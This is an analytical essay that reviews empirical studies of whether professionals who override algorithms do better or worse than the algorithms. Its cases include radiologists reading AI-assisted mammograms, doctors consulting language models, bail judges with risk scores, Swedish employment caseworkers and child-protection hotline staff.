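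The higher detection rate may overstate the medical benefit. Two randomised groups of this size should contain similar numbers of women with cancer, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would probably have stayed hidden for longer than that. Early treatment may save some of these women, but other tumours might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

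The trial cannot show whether the radiologists' overrides helped, because it had no machine-alone arm. A radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, and the control group had no AI output to override. The trial also changed several things at once, including the number of readers, the marks and the instruction to follow the machine on the riskiest 1% unless it was obviously wrong. That instruction limits overrides, but the trial did not test it separately.

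A trial arm in which the algorithm decided alone would first need a rule for turning scores into recalls. If it recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would recall about 10% of those screened, nearly five times as many as the radiologists did. Compared with that rule, the radiologists' judgment prevented many false alarms. A higher threshold would recall fewer women, and the radiologists' contribution might then be smaller or negative.

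Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that replacing them would make screening worse. In a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, and so did AI paired with one radiologist, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

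Trials in colonoscopy have the same gap. In one trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez reviews, software highlighted possible growths during the examination. This raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctors decided which highlighted spots to ignore, but nobody measured what would have happened if they had acted on all of them.

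### Doctors and language models

Language models now often diagnose written cases better than doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model got 67% of emergency room diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them. Some of these tests put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

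Trials that include doctors using the model are more informative about overrides than comparisons of the human alone with the machine alone. Two such trials reached different results. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. Doctors with access to the model closed only two points of the 18-point gap, whereas the typical team in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed closed more than half the gap between human and machine.

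Harmful overrides are not the only possible cause of the shortfall. A doctor with access to a chatbot chooses whether to consult it and what to ask, so may never see the answer it would have given to the full case, let alone reject it. Showing doctors that answer by default might therefore help more than persuading them to trust the chatbot.

In the second trial, the questions were about treating and managing patients. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that a chatbot alone did better than doctors who used internet searches and medical references, and that doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Doctors therefore did better with a chatbot than without one, which the article presents as a success for collaboration, but their own contribution did not measurably improve on the chatbot's answers.

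*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a model made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not help specialists. The less experienced physicians gained much less when the model's answers were biased, so the people who benefit most from a model may be among those least able to correct it.

Physicians trained in AI literacy can still be misled by incorrect AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who received advice without them. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

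Doctors can also influence models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares models' diagnoses before and after they received a clinician's views. Adding an expert's views made the models' lists of diagnoses and next steps overlap more with the clinician's own, so a doctor learns less from a model's agreement if they have already told it what they suspect. When the researchers supplied deliberately misleading views, these had less effect on GPT-5 if it did more reasoning before answering. The extra reasoning also raised its accuracy without clinician input from 75.5% to 82.5%.

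Scores for diagnostic accuracy miss some of the changes doctors make. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising a language model's drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and to what patients expected. Patients may need those changes even when the draft contains no medical error. Doctors who rewrote the text themselves were precise, but this took more effort than telling the model what to change, which introduced errors.

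### Written cases and real patients

Most of these trials of language models used written cases, or vignettes, which let researchers give many doctors the same problem and mark their answers against a known diagnosis. But in a vignette, someone has already examined the patient and selected the facts, so the doctor and the model read the same text. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is confused, ask another question or repeat a doubtful test. Vignettes therefore probably underestimate how often doctors could correct a model.

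The advantage doctors get from private information may nevertheless be shrinking. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical histories improved the radiologists' readings, but the X-ray algorithm could not use them. A language model can read the notes and laboratory results in those histories. The doctor's remaining advantage is information that nobody has recorded, and an experiment based on records cannot measure how much that information is worth.

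Vignettes also leave out conditions that could make overrides worse. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness, time pressure and competing demands to make it harder for physicians to oversee AI. Long use of AI may also weaken doctors' unaided skills. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in colonoscopy. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if doctors do lose skill, they may also become worse at spotting the AI's errors.

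Records from a working hospital system show that radiologists overrode an AI tool less often as they gained experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported at first, and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

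This could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool or that they stopped checking it. If the tool and the mix of patients stayed the same, the radiologists must have made many mistakes in at least one of the two periods. If 12 in every 100 reported clots were false, at least 18 of the 30 early rejections were harmful overrides. If 30 in every 100 were false, the radiologists later accepted at least 18 clots that did not exist, and some patients may have received blood thinners they did not need.

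Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Most patients with a wrongly read scan survive, so the quality of overrides could change noticeably without a visible effect on deaths. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled during the same period.

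## Bail judges who depart from risk scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as security (bail) or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which the judge may depart from. The score is based on facts such as age and past convictions, and predicts whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

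In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants in the highest of six risk categories for new crime and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm still influenced judges, since release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

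The judges had information that the algorithm did not use. The written report they had on each defendant included details of the charge, whether the person was homeless and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions during the hearing.

### Selective labels and the release-rate comparison

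Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. Researchers can observe it only among defendants who were released, so they face the same selective labels problem as Rambjer did with Swedish jobseekers. The problem is severe in these data. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and zero if all of them would have.

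Judges also differ in the share of defendants they release. A judge who releases 95% of defendants might see more misconduct than one who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at judging who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

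When the release rates are equal, the comparison between judge and algorithm does not depend on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose each releases 80 of the same 100 defendants, and 12 of the judge's 80 commit misconduct but 10 of the algorithm's do. The algorithm has released two fewer people who commit misconduct, and therefore detained two fewer who would have behaved well.

The researchers estimate the algorithm's results in three steps:

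1. They take all defendants below a certain score and estimate how this group would have behaved if the court had released everyone in it. The court's rota assigns judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge gets a similar mix. A judge who released nearly everyone in the group therefore shows how the whole group would have behaved. If no judge was that lenient, the researchers plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, draw a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.
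2. They repeat this for a range of scores. The result is a curve showing the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges.
3. They compare each judge's misconduct rate with the curve and estimate what share of judges did better or worse, allowing for luck in the judges' individual records.

### What the overrides did to misconduct

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. The difference is 15% of the average rate, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% estimates in the abstract of their *Review of Economic Studies* article,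 where they also state that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The comparison with a lottery is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct, so on average the judges detained the safer people. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true rate were 15.7%, the detained defendants would have been almost as risky as the released ones. The estimate that nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

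The 90% figure is more robust. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But it would have raised the number who committed misconduct from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to do so.

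Override precision would be misleading here, because most defendants behave well and even a judge who released people at random would score well on it. The published rates imply that about 29% of the people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. About seven in ten of these lenient overrides were therefore corrective, if that means releasing someone who then behaves well. The release-rate comparison instead tests whether judges picked the right people.

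Bail may account for some of the apparent bad judgment. The study counts defendants who could not pay bail as detained, even if the judge expected them to pay and go home. Detention in those cases depended partly on the defendant's money, which may have little to do with risk.

### What the best judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The stronger group includes every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of outperforming the algorithm, so it is larger than the 10% of judges who probably did. Misconduct rates averaged 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's in this group and 3.5 points above it in the other.

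The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal histories. The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information.

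The weaker judges more often detained people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer, although both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

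Some judges also became stricter after hearing an unrelated case. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a crime such as homicide or rape while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The judge who hears such a case is generally not the one who released the defendant, so the case gives little reason to be more cautious with other defendants.

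The stronger judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, addiction treatment or no contact with the victim. These conditions might themselves prevent misconduct. If so, some of the difference that the study attributes to better prediction comes from better choices of release conditions. Discretion would still have improved the results, but teaching other judges to predict more accurately would not reproduce all of the gain.

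Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in, though former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. Past performance was a better guide. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after allowing for chance. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which is a problem for any rule that gives discretion only to skilled decision-makers.

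The stronger judges, like doctors, may have only a temporary advantage, because a newer algorithm could use the same reports. Even with the existing inputs, a more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten an estimated 95% of the judges.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a risk score did no better than a judge and in some respects did worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses the trial's interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Many American courts have adopted the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history. A formula turned the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

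Randomisation avoids the problem of selective labels when comparing decisions made with and without the score. Suppose each group has the same unknown number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of these people with the score and 58 without it, the judge imposed unnecessary cash bail on two fewer people with the score, whatever the total is.

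Seeing the recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions but did not significantly change the error rate. In the terms used for other human-machine teams, the trial found no augmentation. The counts in the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show that the judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it.

No defendants had their cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed. They could see whether cash bail would have been unnecessary when the judge granted a signature bond, but had to consider every possible outcome when the judge imposed cash bail. The range still showed that the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, without clearly missing fewer people who went on to offend.

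The researchers counted unnecessary cash bail as between one hundredth and 100 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to offend. For new crime of any kind, the judge did better overall than the score at weights of 1.78 or more, and neither was clearly better at lower weights.

They also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also chose unnecessary cash bail for more people than the judge did, in every group of defendants they examined. This is evidence against using that model with those instructions, but it is little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or a model with access to the full case file.

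### Why the two studies differ

The judges in the two places rejected recommendations at very similar rates, so a difference in willingness to override is unlikely to explain the results. The Dane County override rates below cover only cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher option | Detention | Cash bail |
| Cases where the score recommended the harsher option | 16% | 36% |
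| Cases where that was the outcome | 17% | 25% |
| Lenient recommendations overridden | 12% | 11% |
| Harsh recommendations overridden | 54% | 48% |
| Comparison at equal rates of release | Yes | No |

The most likely explanation is that the recommendations differed in how strict they were compared with the judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended detention about as often as judges detained people, and the researchers removed any remaining difference by comparing them at equal release rates. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Only about a quarter of all defendants were arrested for a new crime, so many of the additional defendants recommended for cash bail would probably not have been. The score could therefore have produced more unnecessary cash bail even if it identified risky defendants as well as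 the judge did.

The Dane County result thus partly reflects the formula that turned scores into recommendations. A more lenient formula might have done better with the same scores, but the trial cannot show whether it would have, because it did not compare the judge and the score at the same rate of cash bail. Still, an agency that adopts a tool usually adopts its recommendations as well, so the trial made the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt one.

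The judges may also have differed in ability. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the same judge decided cases with and without the score, so its findings may depend on one person or a very small group. If that judge resembled the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the two studies would not conflict.

The algorithms also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city developed its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times, while the Public Safety Assessment is national. A locally fitted tool might predict better, but neither study tested both. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn that such comparisons may reflect the quality of the particular tool. They cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more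 people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. Letting the algorithm decide was clearly better where judges made systematic mistakes, but replacing every human decision was better only under some ways of weighing jail against crime.

The choice of outcome probably matters less. Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates and new arrests, while the Wisconsin researchers analysed them separately. But the judges' results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at arrests for violent crime. The result was also nearly the same when they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

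The studies also measure different things. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so that study cannot show whether the judges would have done worse without it. The Wisconsin trial allows that comparison, but it has far fewer cases and gives only a range for how well the score alone would have done.

### When a recommendation changes and the prediction does not

Tools like these give judges a risk prediction and a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effects of the two. Pretrial officers already told judges by telephone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The state did not change how it calculated risk.

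Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the new law, using high-risk defendants to estimate what would have happened without it. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law should have had little effect if judges used recommendations only as information about risk, because the risk level already contained that information.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, where previously they could choose whether to do so. Some of the increase could therefore have come from judges who had ignored it before. To check this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in decisions there suggested that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright attributes an increase of 30%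 to 40% to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. In the current abstract, Albright makes the broader claim that recommendations may change the consequences of certain decisions. The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and some may have followed recommendations because they took them as instructions from the legislature.

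Elections provide further evidence that judges respond to the risk of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges were presumably no better informed just before an election, so the blame they expected must partly explain their overrides.

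An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much officials trust an algorithm's predictions. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32% on those terms. If the state had set the cut-off to match existing practice, the same predictions would have led to far fewer recommendations of release, and judges would have had less reason to override them.

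Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the effect can be large when a recommendation departs sharply from what judges already do, as it did in Kentucky. Albright's result there concerns leniency and does not show whether judges became better at choosing whom to release.

### Aims that the score leaves out

Like Swedish caseworkers, judges may override a score to pursue an aim the score was not designed to serve. If a judge releases a parent with young children and detains a slightly less risky person without dependants, the decision counts as an error in the release-rate comparison, even if the judge predicted both people's behaviour perfectly.

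Angelova and colleagues' main answer is that the law does not allow judges to pursue aims other than limiting misconduct. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. This is good reason to conclude that most judges served the legal aim less well than the algorithm would have. It does not show that they predicted misconduct badly, because some may have pursued other aims anyway.

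The researchers therefore checked whether judges had other aims. If judges did badly because they favoured the young or people with minor charges, they should have done better when compared with the algorithm only within such a group. But at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers examined, whether defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same underlying risk. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on this measure, so the less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

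These tests do not cover every aim a judge might have. Two defendants of the same age, race and education, facing the same charge, can still differ in whether they would lose a job or a home by going to jail, but the comparison treats their detention as equally harmful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues' results still held after accounting for judges' possible concern about employment and marital status. This makes it less likely that such concerns explain the results, at least for the judges in that study.

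A judge could also reasonably discount a high predicted risk of arrest for someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. But the judges did about as badly when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on policing.

The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a Virginia tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. If judges had always followed it, sentences would probably have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher, which was broadly the trade-off the legislature wanted. Judges who departed from the tool showed leniency based on an offender's age, marital status and employment, and some of that leniency may have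 served a proper aim. They also gave Black offenders longer sentences, which no lawful sentencing aim would justify.

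## Caseworkers in employment, child protection and benefits agencies

Like sentencing judges, Swedish employment caseworkers may properly pursue an aim that their algorithm leaves out. Rambjer used 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022 to test whether their overrides served either of the government's two aims: helping those most at risk and raising total employment.

### Swedish jobseekers and two official aims

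The algorithm recommended independent job search for about 91% of jobseekers and a programme for the rest. Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of the recommendations. They rejected 54% of recommendations for a programme but only 9% of those for independent search. Because the algorithm recommended independent search so often, nearly two thirds of all overrides still sent someone on a programme.

Rambjer measured the first aim, helping those most at risk, by how many of the people left to search alone found work. If programme places go to those who need them most, the remaining jobseekers should have good prospects. Within six months, 56.5% of those the caseworkers left to search alone had found full-time work, compared with an estimated 56.6% under the algorithm. But the caseworkers left a smaller share of people to search alone than the algorithm did, 87%, so that group should have included fewer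 people with poor prospects and had a higher employment rate. When Rambjer adjusted the comparison so that both left the same share to search alone, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges' release rates, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers. An estimated 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

The algorithm did only 1.8 points better than choosing people at random, and the caseworkers did about half a point better than random. The agency had made the algorithm worse by setting different cut-offs for a programme depending on how long a person had been unemployed. The original scores would have done 2.8 points better than random, and only about 5% of caseworkers did better than that.

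For the second aim, raising total employment, Rambjer compared caseworkers who often overrode the algorithm with those who seldom did, since near-random booking gave both groups similar jobseekers. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of all jobseekers who found full-time work within six months. After 12 months, the estimated fall was about half as large and could be due to chance, although total earnings were still around 3% lower. Part of the early loss arose because people on a programme have less time to look for work. Rambjer attributes most of the loss to which people caseworkers sent to programmes rather than how many. Any benefits of training that take more than a year to appear would not show up in these figures.

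Even a perfect forecast of unemployment risk would not settle who should get a place. Detention prevents more misconduct the riskier the defendant is, so a ranking by risk is also a ranking by benefit. A coaching course may do most for someone in the middle. Rambjer proves that ranking jobseekers by risk is always best only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as a person's own prospects improve. Otherwise the right choice depends on how the government weighs its two aims. In Rambjer's model, the value of giving someone a place is

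*α* × (risk of unemployment without the programme) + (1 − *α*) × (gain in the chance of work)

where *α* is the weight on need, between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a programme would raise one jobseeker's chance of work from 20% to 25% and another's from 50% to 65%. The first place is worth 0.8*α* + 0.05(1 − *α*) and the second 0.5*α* + 0.15(1 − *α*), so the second jobseeker should go if *α* is below one quarter. An algorithm that ranks by risk would send the first jobseeker whatever the government's weights.

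Caseworkers therefore had room to improve on the algorithm without predicting risk any better, but they apparently could not tell who would gain from a programme. They had little chance to learn this, because a local office takes over the case once a caseworker places someone on a programme. Even people who look for work on their own usually see a different caseworker at the next meeting.

The reasons caseworkers recorded are more encouraging. They had to give a reason whenever they moved a jobseeker from recommended job search assistance to independent search. The table compares the share of these jobseekers who found full-time work within six months to the 55.6% expected under random assignment.

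| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Difference in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will soon start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good job prospects, in the caseworker's judgment | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already gets help from an employer-and-union fund | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

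A job that starts next month is a broken-leg fact, and caseworkers who acted on it were usually right. Their general judgment of people's prospects also seems to have had some value, though Rambjer warns that the 55.6% benchmark is rough for this group. The company directors and the people with other help found work less often than average, but the agency's rules made them ineligible for the programme. The comparison counts such overrides against the caseworkers, although they followed the rules. Some of the 1.3-point loss may therefore come from eligibility rules missing from the algorithm, or from respect for jobseekers' wishes.

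The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by sending more natives. At the average override rate, employment among natives fell by about 1.6 percentage points within six months, but did not detectably change among immigrants. So natives got fairer access to programmes that seem, at least at first, to have delayed their return to work. Unlike the algorithm, caseworkers also favoured men over women, and they widened an existing gap between older and younger jobseekers.

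The caseworkers who beat the algorithm overrode it less often than the others did. They had no more experience and no higher pay.

### Child protection calls with the wrong score

Child protection hotline staff more clearly have information that the model lacks, because they know what a caller has just reported. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they decide whether to investigate a family or close the call. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from records of past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the call.

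For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required staff to investigate.

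Staff were good at spotting risk that the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the visited families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. When the correct score would have required an investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was right.

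Staff were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and somewhat less than 34% of the correctly calculated ones. If, say, a tenth of the flags were mistaken, staff would have been only 1.3 times as likely to override a mistaken flag as a correct one. They would have had to be more than nine times as likely for their overrides to bring decisions closer to the correctly calculated flags.

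That calculation is too harsh on the staff, because a correctly calculated flag can still be a poor reason to investigate. A call about a family with a troubling history may describe no abuse or neglect, and the county never expected staff to follow the score in every case. The study shows that staff could partly tell miscalculated scores from sound ones, but not whether their overrides as a whole protected children.

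The recalculated scores may also make the staff's judgment look better than it was. They sometimes differed from the original scores because information about a family, such as which adult was the suspected abuser, had changed since the call. If investigators discovered some of this information, the investigation itself could have raised the recalculated score, and staff would seem to have foreseen a risk that nobody knew about at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the software fault.

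Staff could correct the scores because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, where the information the tool had misread was still intact. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Like the clinicians who listened to heart sounds, the staff rejected many wrong outputs, apparently without realising the system was faulty.

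### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random half of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A family kept the same assignment if someone reported it again. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Staff could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

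The researchers matched the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when staff had the tool. Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, or 21%. The fall in the index is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the fall in injuries narrowly misses it. The share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% in the trial, fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This is the most striking result, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

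The teams achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams did not have it. The gains came almost entirely from complicated calls, such as those where the team's notes recorded some uncertainty.

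The staff knew what the caller had alleged. The algorithm lacked this information because the state's servers did not hold the text of new calls, so it relied mainly on a family's past contact with the agency. Under state law, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Staff could also see when another visit might achieve little, as investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score in the year before the call.

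The score gave staff little information that they could not look up themselves, so its main benefit may have been to save them the work of piecing together a family's history. When staff had the tool, they more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and more often distinguished new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff focused more on what had changed for the child.

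The trial shows that teams with the score did better than teams without it (augmentation). The evidence that they also did better than the algorithm alone (synergy) is weaker. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that no child would have been worse off for missing an investigation that staff had ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams still did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was within the margin of error.

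The researchers also checked whether staff should have followed the score a little more. When staff could not see the score, children with the highest score who were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When staff could see it, the figure was 0.1. Requiring an investigation at that score would therefore have added little for staff who had the tool, though it might have helped those without it.

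The simulated rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did. But among children with below-average scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. This gap disappeared when staff had the tool. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills argue that reserving some information for staff can help, because staff then know what they are meant to contribute. This may be good advice where the law already requires a human decision. But an algorithm with access to the new call might identify cases that both staff and the existing tool miss, so an agency that withholds information from the algorithm should have some evidence that the benefit outweighs the risk of missing those cases.

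Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a predictive risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer children had new reports of maltreatment. Discretion therefore worked in Northampton, even though staff there, unlike those in Colorado, acted more often on high scores.

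Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a technical limitation let child protection teams see an algorithm's risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, teams with the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, but this effect weakened over time and did not extend to high-risk families.

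### When one fault affects everyone

The fault in Allegheny County suggests a reason for human review that average accuracy does not reflect. A hundred caseworkers who each misjudge one family in 20 will mostly misjudge different families, while a faulty program makes the same mistake about every family the fault affects.

Suppose staff deciding alone have a 5% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent. They will make 50 errors on average, and almost always between 35 and 65. Now suppose a machine has a one-in-20 chance of a fault that makes all 1,000 decisions wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. It will also make 50 errors on average, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. Many people would consider the machine worse, especially if its errors all fell on the same town or ethnic group.

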